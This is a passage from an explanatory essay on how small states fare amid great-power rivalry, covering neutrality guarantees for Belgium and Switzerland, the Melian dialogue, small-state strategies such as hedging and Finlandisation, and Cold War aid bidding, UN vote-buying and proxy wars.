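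The guarantee also helped Belgium after the invasion. In February 1916 Britain, France and Russia promised to keep fighting until Belgium regained its independence. Belgium did so in 1918, but only after more than four years of occupation, so the guarantee gave it much less protection than the treaties had promised.

Germany accepted the end of both neutrality regimes in the Treaty of Versailles, and Belgium allied itself with France. In the Locarno treaty of 1925 (text in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*), the parties guaranteed the Belgian–German and French–German frontiers "collectively and severally", which ruled out a reading like Derby's. But the other parties took no military action when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. Belgium decided that its commitments were more likely to drag it into a war than to protect it. In April 1937 Britain and France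 agreed to release it from them while still guaranteeing its independence, as Papers Past's *Agreement Reached* reported.

Belgium now had promises of help and owed none in return, but its neutrality made those promises harder to keep. Belgium would not let British and French troops in before an attack, even after it captured German invasion plans in January 1940. When Germany invaded on 10 May, the Allied armies entered Belgium the same day to defend it. The main German force came through the Ardennes behind them and cut them off, and the Belgian army surrendered on 28 May. This time the guarantors had kept their promise without hesitating over its wording, but they were defeated. Luxembourg, which had almost no army, fell within a day, and Germany later annexed it in all but name.

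### Why did Switzerland escape?

The guarantee of 1815 can't be the main reason Switzerland escaped invasion, because Belgium's was at least as strong. It may have helped in the First World War. In 1914 Germany congratulated the Swiss on their determination to defend their neutrality while it was demanding that Belgium give up its own. Both alliances had armies near the Swiss border, and each had reason to keep the other from attacking its flank through Switzerland. The French planned to counter a German attack through Switzerland, so a German general could not assume that the Swiss would fight alone.

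This explanation does not fit what happened from June 1940. France had fallen, Italy had joined the war on Germany's side, and the two countries held nearly all the land around Switzerland. No guarantor could have sent an army to defend it. German staff officers drew up invasion plans, but Hitler never ordered an invasion.

The Germans had a pretext for invading Switzerland in the Second World War. In a French town they found papers showing that the Swiss commander, Henri Guisan, had secretly discussed joint defence with the French army. After invading Belgium in 1914, they had found records of similar talks between British and Belgian officers in 1906 and used them to justify the invasion. They kept the Swiss papers but did not act on them. In both cases, whether the neutral country had strictly observed its obligations seems to have had little effect on its fate.

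Switzerland's terrain and army explain more of why it was not invaded. It mobilised about 430,000 soldiers in September 1939, roughly a tenth of its population. After the fall of France, General Guisan moved most of them into the Alps, where they could have held out for a long time, although this left the cities and most of the people exposed. In the First World War, the German army's route to Paris through Belgium was flat and had dense railways, whereas a route through Switzerland would have crossed mountains and led to southern France. But Germany conquered Norway and Greece in the Second World War despite their mountains, so terrain can't be the whole explanation.

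Switzerland was also useful to both sides. Trains carried German coal to Italy through its tunnels, its factories sold Germany weapons, and its central bank bought about 1.2 billion francs' worth of gold from the Reichsbank, some of it looted. Switzerland represented the Allies' interests in enemy capitals, and the Allies could collect intelligence on Swiss territory. Although usefulness is often a reason to conquer a country, the Swiss had prepared to blow up the Alpine tunnels, so an invasion would probably have destroyed the route that the invader most wanted and could already use without fighting.

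Morgenthau thought Switzerland survived because it was unattractive to conquerors, not because of the balance of power. He was right that the balance did not protect it in 1940. The Swiss made conquest not worthwhile for Germany partly by preparing to fight and partly by trading with it, and it is very hard to say how much each contributed. Luck also mattered, because Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and never had time to reconsider. If Germany had won the war, it might not have left Switzerland alone.

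### When the guarantees held

The guarantees held best when the guarantors distrusted one another. Guarantors who agreed could abolish the state they protected, as happened in Cracow. In 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia made the city a neutral republic under their protection. After an uprising in 1846, Austria annexed it with the consent of the other two. Britain and France, which had signed the treaty that created the republic, protested, but they had no vital interest there and no easy way to reach it.

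Rivalry between neighbours did little to protect a state if one of them stayed outside the guarantee. Littell describes an early attempt to protect Poland, in which Austria and Prussia secretly agreed in July 1791 to guarantee its territory and hoped that Russia would join them. Catherine II refused to commit herself, and in 1793 Prussia broke its promise and joined her in taking more of Poland.

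Belgium and Luxembourg were safer while an invader had little to gain by crossing them, which changed once France fortified its frontier. Guarantors could not prevent that change, but they could make an invasion riskier. Britain did this for Belgium in 1870 by specifically threatening whichever side invaded it first, at a time when British help might have decided the war. In 1914 Britain's threat was less clear, and the small army it could send at once did not frighten the German generals. Distant guarantors added almost no protection. According to Littell, Austria and Russia never showed any interest in upholding Belgium's or Luxembourg's neutrality.

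A neutral state's own strength also mattered, though it was never enough alone. Belgium's forts held up the Germans for days in 1914, and its army was still fighting at the end of the war. This made it easier for the Allies to come to Belgium's aid and harder for them to bargain it away. The powers had forbidden Luxembourg to rebuild its fortress or keep a real army, because either might have alarmed a neighbour. That helped prevent a war in 1867, but it left Luxembourg with no defence except the guarantee.

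## What can a small state do when great powers compete around it?

Unlike Belgium and Luxembourg, the Aegean island of Melos had no treaty promising to respect its neutrality when an Athenian fleet arrived in 416 BC and demanded that it submit. Spartan colonists had founded Melos, but it stayed out of the war between Athens and Sparta until Athenian raids on its land made it hostile. The Athenians brought 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, puts the island's entire population at perhaps 3,000.

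### The argument at Melos

Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue in *The Peloponnesian War*. He was in exile at the time and must have relied on other people's reports, so the wording is his own.

The Athenian envoys begin by refusing to discuss justice, which they think matters only between equals. Between unequals, they say, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians reply that fair dealing is in everyone's interest, including Athens's, because Athens may one day be defeated and need mercy. This does not worry the envoys, who expect that Sparta, which also rules over others, would treat a beaten Athens less harshly than Athens's own rebellious subjects would.

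The Melians then offer to be friends with Athens and allies of neither side. The envoys refuse because Athens's subjects would see friendship with an independent island as a sign of weakness and Melian hatred as evidence of power. The Melians warn that every other neutral will expect to be attacked next and turn against Athens. The envoys answer that mainland neutrals feel free and will be slow to prepare against Athens. They worry more about islanders outside the empire and resentful subjects within it.

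Finally, the Melians say that giving in would be cowardly, and that they trust in the gods and in Sparta. They think Sparta will help out of kinship and self-interest, because abandoning a colony would cost Sparta the confidence of its friends. The Athenian envoys reply that the Spartans avoid danger and won't cross to an island while Athens controls the sea. They offer to let Melos keep its land if it pays tribute.

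The Melians refused. Sparta sent nobody to help, and Melos surrendered that winter after a siege and some treachery inside the city. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists there.

A rough calculation helps explain Athens's concern about its reputation. In 425 BC Athens had assessed Melos for 15 talents of silver a year, about 1 per cent of the tribute it was demanding from everyone. Suppose that sparing Melos raised by 2 percentage points the chance of a revolt that would cost Athens half its tribute. The expected loss would be 1 per cent of the tribute, about the same as Melos's assessment. Proving that they were harmless did not help the Melians, because Athens was worried about what other islands would learn from their independence.

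The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* calls the Athenian reasoning seriously flawed because Melos was no real threat and destroying it did not change the course of the war. The first point does not address what worried the envoys, but the second is somewhat persuasive, since the example of Melos did not keep Chios loyal once Athens looked weak. Chios, which had supplied six of the ships sent to Melos, revolted in 412 BC, the year after Athens lost an army and a fleet in Sicily.

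### What did Thucydides mean?

Bosworth thinks the dialogue is aimed more at the Melian leaders than at Athens, though many readers take it as an indictment of Athens. The Athenian assembly had already ordered the conquest, so the envoys could only try to get a surrender before anyone was hurt. They spoke bluntly because their audience was a small ruling group that had the most to lose from Athenian rule and had refused to let them address the people. Thucydides had already described the fate of Scione, which revolted from Athens in 423 BC. A Spartan general came to praise the rebels and made them fine promises, but Sparta then abandoned the city, and the Athenians killed its men. Neighbouring Mende, which also revolted but fell quickly, kept its property and its constitution.

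James (2024), in *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue*, objects that the Athenian envoys were giving advice about a danger their own city had created. He compares them to a kidnapper who tells parents to pay the ransom because children belong with their families. The Athenians were also hypocrites, because they were proud of having refused to submit to Persia against similar odds. Patrick Porter, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Thucydides was a Realist*, thinks both sides express part of what Thucydides believed, and that the fate of Melos shows how dangerous it can be to rely on principles or kinship.

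Bosworth and James disagree less about Melos than about whom to blame. James himself observes that a kidnapped child's parents could decide on their own that they should pay the ransom, however vile the kidnapper is. If Melos had accepted the Athenian terms, it would have lost control of its foreign policy and so died as a state by Fazal's definition, but its people would probably have lived.

### Six strategies

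*The Foreign Policies of Small States* (Elman 1995) draws on earlier writers to define a small state as one with little capacity to threaten a great power or to defend itself against one that is "equally motivated". A small state may still hold off a great power that cares less about the outcome. Robert Rothstein wrote in *Alliances and Small Powers* (1968) that a small power knows it can't obtain security mainly by its own efforts. Michael Handel's *Weak States in the International System* (1981) distinguished the strength a weak state has at home from the strength it can borrow from others.

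The strategies in the table affect different parts of a great power's calculation. In the terms used earlier for buffer states, a small state C is safer from a great power A when *q* (the chance that A's rival B will take C if A doesn't) is lower, or when *k* (the net cost of taking C), *r* (the chance that B will fight) or *W* (the cost of that war) is higher.

| Strategy | How it is meant to work | What the small state needs |
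|---|---|---|
| Balancing | B needs C's help, so it is more likely to fight for C (higher *r*) | An army or a location worth having, and an ally within reach |
| Bandwagoning | A gets most of what it wants without conquest, so it has less to gain by taking C (higher *k*) | Something to offer, and a neighbour with limited aims |
| Armed neutrality | A believes that C can keep B out (lower *q*) and would resist A too (higher *k*) | A capable army and the trust of both sides |
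| Hedging | A and B both do better out of an independent C than by forcing it to choose | Something both want, and the ability to change course |
| Seeking a protector | An outside power might fight for C (higher *r* and *W*) | A location or service the protector values |
| Making conquest costly | A would lose too much in taking and holding C (higher *k*) | Difficult terrain or good weapons, and people willing to fight |

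At Melos, *r* was close to zero and *k* was negative, because the Athenians expected to gain from the conquest itself. Bandwagoning was the only promising strategy of the six.

### Taking sides

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states usually balance against threats, which they judge by a state's strength, distance, ability to attack and apparent intentions. He expected weak states to bandwagon more often than strong ones, because they add little to a coalition. *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017) contrasts this with Eric Labs's finding that weak states bandwagon as rarely as great powers do.

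In *The Power of Small States* (1959), Fox studied the wartime diplomacy of Turkey, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Spain. She found that small states tended to give more to whichever side was winning, which made the imbalance worse. Spain leaned towards Germany in 1940 and went back to strict neutrality in 1943. This only partly supports Walt, because a government can make concessions to the stronger side without joining it.

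Turkey balanced successfully after the Second World War. In 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a share in defending the Turkish Straits, its navy's only way out of the Black Sea, and revived claims to land in eastern Turkey. Turkey turned to the United States, which gave it military aid from 1947. Turkey sent a brigade to the Korean War and joined NATO in 1952, and the Soviet government dropped its territorial claims in 1953. Turkey had a large army and a location the United States did not want the Soviet Union to control.

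Czechoslovakia also had a good army, as well as border fortifications and an alliance with France. But France did not border Czechoslovakia and had no plan for a serious attack on Germany. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the borderlands where most of the fortifications stood. German troops occupied Prague six months later.

Thorhallsson and Steinsson report that allies honour their commitments in most cases. This should encourage small states, especially since attackers tend to choose victims whose allies look unreliable. But the finding covers alliances of every kind, and a small state may depend on a single ally.

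Small states could also combine with one another. Canada's prime minister argued for something similar in January 2026, while the United States was pressing Denmark, its NATO ally, to give up Greenland. He said that countries between the great powers can compete for favour or "combine to create a third path with impact" (investingLive, 2026), but he was speaking about middle powers, which have more power to combine. Rothstein thought that alliances made up only of small powers had little military value, and preferred alliances that also included several great powers. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had an alliance of small powers in the 1930s, but they had directed it against Hungary, and it did not help them against Germany.

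In the same speech, *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) quoted the Athenians' line about the strong and the weak and warned countries not to hope that "compliance will buy safety". The history of the Baltic states supports his warning. In the autumn of 1939, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave the Soviet Union military bases in return for promises to respect their sovereignty, but Stalin wanted full control. According to Kimball (2015), he waited in the hope that they would "Sovietize themselves", and the fall of France then made him suspect a deal between Britain and Germany. When he occupied them in June 1940, he already had garrisons there.

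Yet complying with a great power sometimes does keep a small state safe. When Japanese troops landed in Thailand in December 1941, the government stopped fighting within hours. It soon became Japan's ally, and Japan left it in office. Thailand declared war on the United States, but its minister in Washington refused to deliver the declaration and organised a resistance movement with American help. In 1944 the prime minister who had made the alliance fell from power, and Thailand came out of the war independent, though it had to return land it had taken from its neighbours. This outcome depended on Japan being defeated within a few years and on Thailand having leaders on both sides of the war.

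### Staying out and fighting back

A neutral state must convince each rival that the other won't be able to use its territory. Norway failed to do this in 1940. Germany imported Swedish iron ore through the Norwegian port of Narvik, Britain wanted to stop the trade, and Norway's forces were too weak to keep either of them out. Each suspected, with good reason, that the other was planning to get there first. Britain laid mines in Norwegian waters on 8 April, and Germany invaded the next day.

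Sweden stayed out of the war with a stronger army and a good deal of compromise. It sold Germany iron ore, let German soldiers travel through the country on leave and allowed a division to cross to Finland in 1941. It stopped the leave traffic in August 1943, when Germany was losing. Thorhallsson and Steinsson cite the political scientist Efraim Karsh, who thought a neutral state survives by seeming harmless and being more useful as a neutral than as an ally or a conquest. Sweden was useful to Germany, but Germany also had less reason to take on another army because invading Norway had given it most of what it wanted in Scandinavia.

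A small state can also try to inflict such heavy losses that an attacker gives up on conquering it, as Finland did with the help of the cold in the winter of 1939–40. The two Boer republics in South Africa also made conquest difficult, but they lost. Britain and its colonies sent about 450,000 soldiers to defeat them between 1899 and 1902, and more than 40,000 people, black and white, died in British camps. Resistance deters an attack only if the attacker foresees the losses and thinks they would outweigh the gains. The British had expected a short war, and by the time they realized it would be a long one, they did not want to be seen to lose.

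Small states may have better odds in war today. Thorhallsson and Steinsson cite research by Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who found that the weaker side did badly in wars between 1800 and 1949 but has done better than the stronger side since 1950. This may be because advanced weapons have spread and democracies are reluctant to accept casualties. But the weaker side often won by outlasting an occupation that its people had to endure.

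### Hedging: Siam between Britain and France

*Revisiting Responses to Power Preponderance* criticises scholars for treating balancing and bandwagoning as almost the only choices. Much recent work deals with hedging, which the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik describes as seeking insurance when stakes and uncertainty are both high. A state that hedges avoids taking sides, does some things that please each power and others that displease it, and keeps a fallback position. A state can hedge just to avoid danger, without trying to win aid from two patrons at once.

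Siam, as Thailand was called until 1939, hedged between Britain, which was taking over Burma to its west, and France, which was taking over Indochina to its east. In 1855 King Mongkut signed a treaty that limited duties on British goods to 3 per cent and let a British consul judge British subjects. He soon gave France, the United States and others similar terms. Britain got most of the trade without the expense of governing the country, and no single power had exclusive rights. Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn hired a Belgian as his general adviser, Danes for the navy and Germans for the railways, partly so that neither neighbour could run the government from inside.

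This did not keep the French out. In July 1893 two French gunboats fought their way up the river to Bangkok, and France demanded the land east of the Mekong, most of what is now Laos. Siam hoped for British support, but Britain advised it to settle. Siam gave up the territory and paid an indemnity.

Britain wanted to keep France away from Burma and the Malay peninsula. In January 1896 the two powers agreed that neither would send troops into the central river basin around Bangkok without the other's consent. They did not consult Siam, and they promised nothing about its outlying territory. Siam gave France more land in 1904 and 1907, including the province that contains Angkor, and transferred four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return for these later concessions, Siam got, among other things, a British loan for a railway and more power to try foreign subjects in its own courts.

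Burma shows how much Siam depended on its neighbours' restraint. King Thibaw of Burma also sought a second European partner and signed a commercial treaty with France in January 1885. British officials feared that France would gain control of the country, and a dispute over a British timber company gave them a pretext to act. Britain invaded in November and annexed what was left of Burma on 1 January 1886. France was busy with a war in Vietnam and did not help. By approaching France, Thibaw had raised *q* in British eyes without raising *r*.

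Siam had some advantages that its kings had not created. It lay between the British and French empires, while Burma bordered British India, and by the 1890s both empires had taken a good deal of land in the region and could see the use of a buffer between them. But Siam's rulers also gave Britain few reasons to complain about trade, and they surrendered distant territory instead of risking the centre, which a state with no outlying land could not have done.

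### Seeking a protector

The political scientists Alyson Bailes, Bradley Thayer and Baldur Thorhallsson argue that small states need more from a stronger partner than an ordinary alliance provides. In their "shelter" theory, a small state also needs economic help in a crisis, diplomatic backing and contact with a larger society's ideas and education. In return, it gives up some of its freedom to decide for itself.

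Iceland has no army, and Britain occupied it in 1940 despite its neutrality. American troops took over the next year. Thorhallsson and Steinsson call Iceland lucky to have mattered strategically, because Britain and the United States rewarded it generously for its cooperation. It could also use the American air base at Keflavík as leverage when it quarrelled with Britain over fishing rights, and Britain accepted a 200-mile Icelandic fishing zone in 1976. The United States closed the base in 2006. When Iceland's banks were failing two years later, the American central bank lent dollars to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden but turned Iceland down. Iceland no longer had the base to bargain with, though that may not be why it was refused.

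The kingdom of eastern Georgia did much worse. In 1783 King Erekle II accepted Russian protection against Persia, and Russia promised to preserve his territory and dynasty. When a Persian army sacked Tbilisi in 1795, Russian help did not arrive in time. Russia annexed the kingdom in 1801. A protector strong enough to keep others out may be strong enough to take the country itself, most easily when it shares a border. Distance makes this less likely but isn't a complete safeguard, as the Danes have found over Greenland.

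### Finland after 1944

Finland combined several of these strategies. It fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, the second time alongside Germany, and then fought the Germans until 1945. Under the armistice of September 1944, it again gave up the land it had lost in 1940, leased the Soviet Union a naval base near Helsinki and agreed to pay $300 million in reparations, in the form of goods. But the Soviet army never occupied the country. The Finns had held off a large offensive that summer, and Stalin wanted his troops for the advance on Germany.

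Finnish leaders concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to be sure nobody would attack it through Finland. They turned down American Marshall Plan aid in 1947. In April 1948 they signed a treaty promising to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland. Soviet troops could come to help only if both governments agreed, and Finland did not have to fight outside its own borders. The preamble recognised Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts. These choices lowered *q*, because the Soviet Union had less reason to fear that the West would use Finland, and they left Finland with an army that would make the country hard to occupy.

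The policy limited democracy at home. In 1958 the Soviet Union recalled its ambassador and held up trade talks until a government it disliked resigned. In 1961 it asked for military consultations, and the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen withdrew from the next election. Newspapers and publishers avoided offending Moscow. West German politicians called this "Finlandisation" and warned that it could happen to their country. But Finland kept competitive elections and a market economy, recovered the naval base in 1956 and signed a trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973.

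Accommodation alone does not explain this. Like Finland's government, Czechoslovakia's worked closely with Moscow after the war and turned down Marshall aid, yet the Communists, who were the largest party and controlled the police, seized power there in February 1948. In Finland the Communists and their allies had about a quarter of the seats in parliament, and they lost the interior ministry that year. Elman argues that scholars exaggerate how far outside pressure determines a small state's policy. Her evidence comes from the United States before 1900, but the contrast between Finland and Czechoslovakia suggests she is right about more recent cases too.

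Geography also helped. Finland was not on the main route between Germany and Moscow, and a Soviet occupation might have pushed neutral Sweden into NATO. Finland therefore had some protection from a Western alliance it could not join. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Finns decided staying outside NATO was now the greater risk, and they joined in April 2023 with the large conscript army they had kept throughout.

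## When does rivalry among the powerful benefit weaker third parties?

Cold War rivalry gave Finland some protection, but some other weak states even got the rivals to pay them. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel called a party that profits from a quarrel between two others the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who enjoys".

Sometimes the third party gains without doing anything. The rivals may be too busy holding each other back to stop it taking what it wants, or one of them may do it a favour to annoy the other. Simmel thought the English laws protecting factory workers came partly from Tory spite against liberal manufacturers. The third party can gain more when both rivals want its support and it can set conditions for giving it.

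The third party can be very weak. When two large parties in a parliament are nearly equal, a tiny one can decide the vote and demand large concessions in return. Simmel thought the same could happen between large and small states, just as a state with 2 units of strength was essential between two states with 49 each. But the third party has to be free to choose. Simmel's example was the Centre Party in the German parliament, whose principles committed it on only a few questions, so it could bargain with its vote on the rest. No liberal would offer the Social Democrats anything to oppose a tariff on wheat, because they were certain to oppose it anyway.

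The third party loses its advantage when the rivals unite, even if they still dislike each other. In English industry, carpenters, plumbers and boilermakers often fought over which trade should do a job, and an employer could keep wages down by threatening to hire a different trade. Simmel describes a proposal to fix a standard wage for each task, whoever did it, which would have stopped the employer from profiting even if the trades kept quarrelling.

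### A bidding example

Suppose a client's alignment is worth 10 to patron A and 8 to patron B, and the client loses 1 by aligning, perhaps in trade. If A is the only patron and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the client may get little more than the 1 it loses. If both patrons bid, B will go up to 8, so A has to offer about 8.

What the client gets depends on the second-highest bidder. If A valued the client at 100, it would still have to offer only about 8. A client therefore gains much more from being fairly useful to two great powers than from being vital to one, unless it bargains well. At A's original valuation, a client that could make A split the gains equally would get 5.5 even without a second bidder.

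If B agrees not to bid, the price falls back to just over 1. A saves about 7 and can give B a share. Burke warned of a worse kind of collusion, in which the two patrons, Prussia and Austria, would divide the client itself.

Now suppose B has no use for the client and values it at 8 only because B would lose 8 if A had it. Suppose too that B can destroy the client at a cost of 5. B will then bid no more than 5, so A can win by bidding slightly more. But B still has a reason to destroy the client after losing the auction, because spending 5 would avoid a loss of 8. The client is safe only if A's protection, or something else, raises the cost of destroying it above 8.

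| Situation | What the client gets | Gain after its cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One patron makes a final offer | just over 1 | almost nothing |
| A and B bid against each other | about 8 | about 7 |
| B agrees not to bid | just over 1 | almost nothing |
| B only wants to keep A out, and can destroy the client for 5 | about 5 | about 4, unless B then destroys it |

### Egypt and the Aswan dam

In the 1950s Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted to build a dam on the Nile at Aswan. The World Bank had been considering a loan for two years, but according to Time's *Egypt Granite Wall*, the United States began to act only after the Soviet Union offered $300 million. Nasser had also just bought Soviet-bloc weapons through Czechoslovakia. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered nearly $70 million in grants for the first stage, and the World Bank prepared to lend $200 million.

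Nasser told American officials that he disliked the idea of an army of Communist engineers in Egypt as much as they did. Time's *Egypt a Yes for Aswan Dam* nonetheless judged that the threat to bring them in had "served him well", although he settled for about half of the $600 million commitment he once demanded. The talks then stalled. The Third World Centre for Water Management's *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (2026) attributes this to Western conditions that Egypt saw as infringing its sovereignty, and to an American attempt to tie the money to Egypt's cooperation in the region.

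By July 1956 American officials doubted that Moscow had made Egypt a competing offer. George Allen, in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State*, passed on one report of an interest-free Soviet loan of $400 million, repayable in cotton over sixty years. A British report said that the Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, had made no firm offer. Allen speculated that Nasser had nothing from Moscow and needed a Western commitment before he went there to negotiate. He advised the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, not to proceed for the moment, partly because Iraq, Turkey and Iran, which had already sided with the West, would react badly. A patron that gives generous aid to an undecided state gives its loyal clients a reason to ask for more, or to become less loyal.

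Dulles withdrew the American offer on 19 July. He thought Nasser was playing the two powers off against each other, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. A few days later, JTA's *Nasser May Seek to Cover His Aswan Dam Failure by Attacking Israel* reported that Shepilov was not inclined to pay for the dam either, so for a short time neither power was offering to fund it. Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal within a week of Dulles's decision, and Israel, Britain and France invaded that autumn. Egypt kept the canal largely because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the invaders out.

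The Soviet Union did return with credits of $100 million for the dam's first stage in 1958 and $216 million for the second in 1960, according to a table by the CIA (1972). JTA's *Khrushchev to Visit Nasser in Cairo* reports that Egypt would repay the first credit over 12 years at 2.5 per cent interest, starting only when the first stage was complete. NATO (1959) estimated that this credit covered only about a quarter of the foreign currency the dam required, and thought the prestige of backing the dam might matter more to Moscow than the economic ties.

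So rivalry probably helped Egypt get its dam, though it is hard to say how much. The World Bank might eventually have lent the money anyway. The final deal also consisted of loans, whereas the West had offered a grant for the first stage. The dam's reservoir displaced about 100,000 Nubians in Egypt and Sudan by flooding their homes.

Accepting Soviet help also made it harder for Egypt to change sides. By 1971 the Soviet Union was buying almost 40 per cent of Egypt's cotton crop, and the CIA thought losing this trade would cause critical problems that might take years to overcome. Egypt still changed sides. President Anwar Sadat expelled most of his Soviet military advisers in July 1972, and by the end of the decade Egypt was one of the largest recipients of American aid.

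Few countries had Egypt's opportunities. A poor country that neither side particularly wanted to win over could stay neutral and still get very little aid. By the end of 1960, twenty countries had accepted economic aid from the Soviet bloc and China, but NATO calculated that six of them had received 80 per cent of it. India received 25 per cent of the total, the United Arab Republic (Egypt's union with Syria) 21 per cent and Indonesia 17 per cent.

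### Allies that could not switch

Some client states had leverage even though nobody expected them to change sides. In "The Big Influence of Small Allies" (1971), the political scientist Robert Keohane described how weak allies influenced American policy by bargaining directly, working with sympathetic parts of the American government, and appealing to the public and interest groups. Fifty years later, in *Influencing the United States*, William James added to Keohane's list the political and institutional bonds that junior allies build with Washington.

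Portugal was a dictatorship that would never have joined the Soviet bloc, so it could not credibly offer the Azores to Moscow. But it could refuse to let the United States keep its important air base there. The United States had criticised Portuguese rule in Angola at the United Nations in 1961, but became much more restrained as the lease on the base neared its end in 1962. This bargain harmed Angolans, since it reduced the pressure on Portugal to grant them independence.

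South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had even less choice of patron. In June 1953 he freed about 27,000 North Korean prisoners to try to wreck an armistice he opposed. The United States won his grudging acceptance by promising a defence treaty, economic aid and a larger South Korean army. Rhee had leverage because he could cause trouble and because the United States feared losing South Korea, a fear that would have been much weaker without the Soviet Union.

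Cases like these don't show how often weak allies tried the same tactics and failed, so researchers have studied payments they can count.

### The price of a vote at the United Nations

The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten temporary members that serve two-year terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) examined whether developing countries receive more aid while they hold a temporary seat. They compared each country's aid in years with and without a seat between 1946 and 2001, adjusting for worldwide and regional trends. Countries received 59 per cent more American aid while they held a seat, or about $16 million a year for a typical country, and 8 per cent more aid from the United Nations.

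They then ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest third of years, a seat brought essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest third, it brought nearly 170 per cent more, or about $45 million. Countries could not have timed their terms to fall in busy years, because they campaign for seats years in advance and can't know what crises will come up.

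The timing also suggests the donors were paying for votes. Aid rose in the year a country won its seat, stayed high during its term and returned to roughly its old level afterward. If membership had drawn attention to a country's poverty, the extra aid should have lasted longer. Much of the extra UN money seems to have come from UNICEF, the children's agency, whose directors had all been American.

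The average increase of 59 per cent just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 150 per cent. The UN average of 8 per cent is indistinguishable from zero. The results for the busiest years are stronger, but the size of the increase is still very uncertain. Kuziemko and Werker also could not show that the money changed any votes.

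Even so, the study is good evidence that the aid a weak state can get depends on what it can offer at a particular moment. One index that Kuziemko and Werker cite gives each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent of the Council's formal voting power, compared with 19.6 per cent for each permanent member. Great powers may still give temporary members aid because winning a vote makes a war look legitimate. A seat can also put aid at risk. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf War of 1990–91.

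### Who inside the client benefits?

A government that can play two patrons off against each other can get money without conditions. Whether this benefits its people depends on the government. Mobutu's regime in Zaire received hundreds of millions of dollars of aid a year while it supported the fight against communists in neighbouring Angola. Donors could threaten to cut off aid unless Mobutu reformed, but he had little reason to believe them while they needed him.

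Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argued that Western threats of this kind became credible only once the Soviet Union was no longer a rival. He reanalysed data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only in the later part of the period.

In *Aid is Not Oil*, Bermeo (2016) studied 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010. She counted a country as moving towards democracy if its score rose by at least 3 points in a year on a scale from −10 to 10. Up to 1990, countries that received more aid from democratic donors were less likely to make such a move. From 1993, this link held only among the five countries that received the most American military aid each year.

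The end of the Cold War may not be the whole explanation, because donors also began to care more about democracy at about the same time. But the exception fits the idea that a patron overlooks repression in a client it badly needs. Bermeo also found no sign that oil revenue, which governments can spend as they please, became less of an obstacle to democracy after the Cold War. The change therefore probably came from how donors gave aid and not from something that weakened dictators everywhere.

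These results make it hard to say that a "state" benefited from rivalry. Mobutu's government in Zaire gained from the Cold War, but many Zaireans would probably have been better off if he had had less money. The end of the rivalry could also hurt ordinary people badly. When Cuba lost its Soviet aid and trade, its economy shrank by about a third in three years.

### Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan

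In some countries the rivals armed opposing sides or sent their own troops. The death tolls are rough estimates because nobody kept reliable records and researchers disagree about which deaths to include.

| War | Main outside support | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | Soviet Union and China for the North; the United States and its allies for the South | 2 to 3 million |
| Vietnam, 1955–75 | Soviet Union and China for the North; the United States and its allies for the South | 1 million to more than 3 million |
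| Angola, 1975–2002 | Soviet Union and Cuba for the government; South Africa and, at times, the United States for the rebels | at least 500,000 |
| Afghanistan, 1979–92 | Soviet Union for the government; the United States, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia for the rebels | 500,000 to 2 million |

The United States and China fought each other directly in Korea, but most of the dead were Koreans. In Angola, civil conflict killed nearly 10 per cent of the population after independence, according to Ann Hironaka's *Neverending Wars*.

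Great-power rivalry did not cause all these deaths. Vietnamese communists were fighting France before either superpower was heavily involved, and Angola's independence movements were already fighting one another when Portugal left. It is harder to estimate how many people would have died if outsiders had stayed away. A government or rebel movement without foreign weapons might have lost quickly, but a quick victory can also end in a massacre.

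A client state can use the rivalry between its patrons to get more aid and still suffer terribly, as North Vietnam did. The Soviet Union and China had fallen out by the early 1960s, and each wanted to look like the better friend of a communist revolution. The Soviet Union supplied anti-aircraft missiles, and China sent about 320,000 support troops between 1965 and 1969. North Vietnam's leaders probably got more help than one patron would have given them, and they didn't have to obey either. They used it to keep fighting a war that they eventually won, but that killed an enormous number of Vietnamese.

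### Did outside support lengthen the wars?

Outside patrons can afford to keep a war going because they contribute mostly money and weapons. Suppose a patron would lose 8 units if its client were defeated, and supplying weapons uses 1 unit a year. The patron could supply its client for seven years and still lose less than it would from a defeat, even if the country at war lost 10 units every year. If the other patron makes the same calculation, each will supply enough to prevent its client's defeat.

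Noel Anderson's *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars* (2016) found this pattern by combining statistics on all civil wars fought between 1975 and 2009 with detailed histories of Angola and Afghanistan. He argues that rival patrons often care more about not losing than about winning. Helping a client win outright might provoke the other patron to send troops, which could lead to a much larger war. So each patron gives its client enough to survive but not enough to finish the war. This caution may protect the great powers from each other, but it is very bad for the people living where the war is fought.

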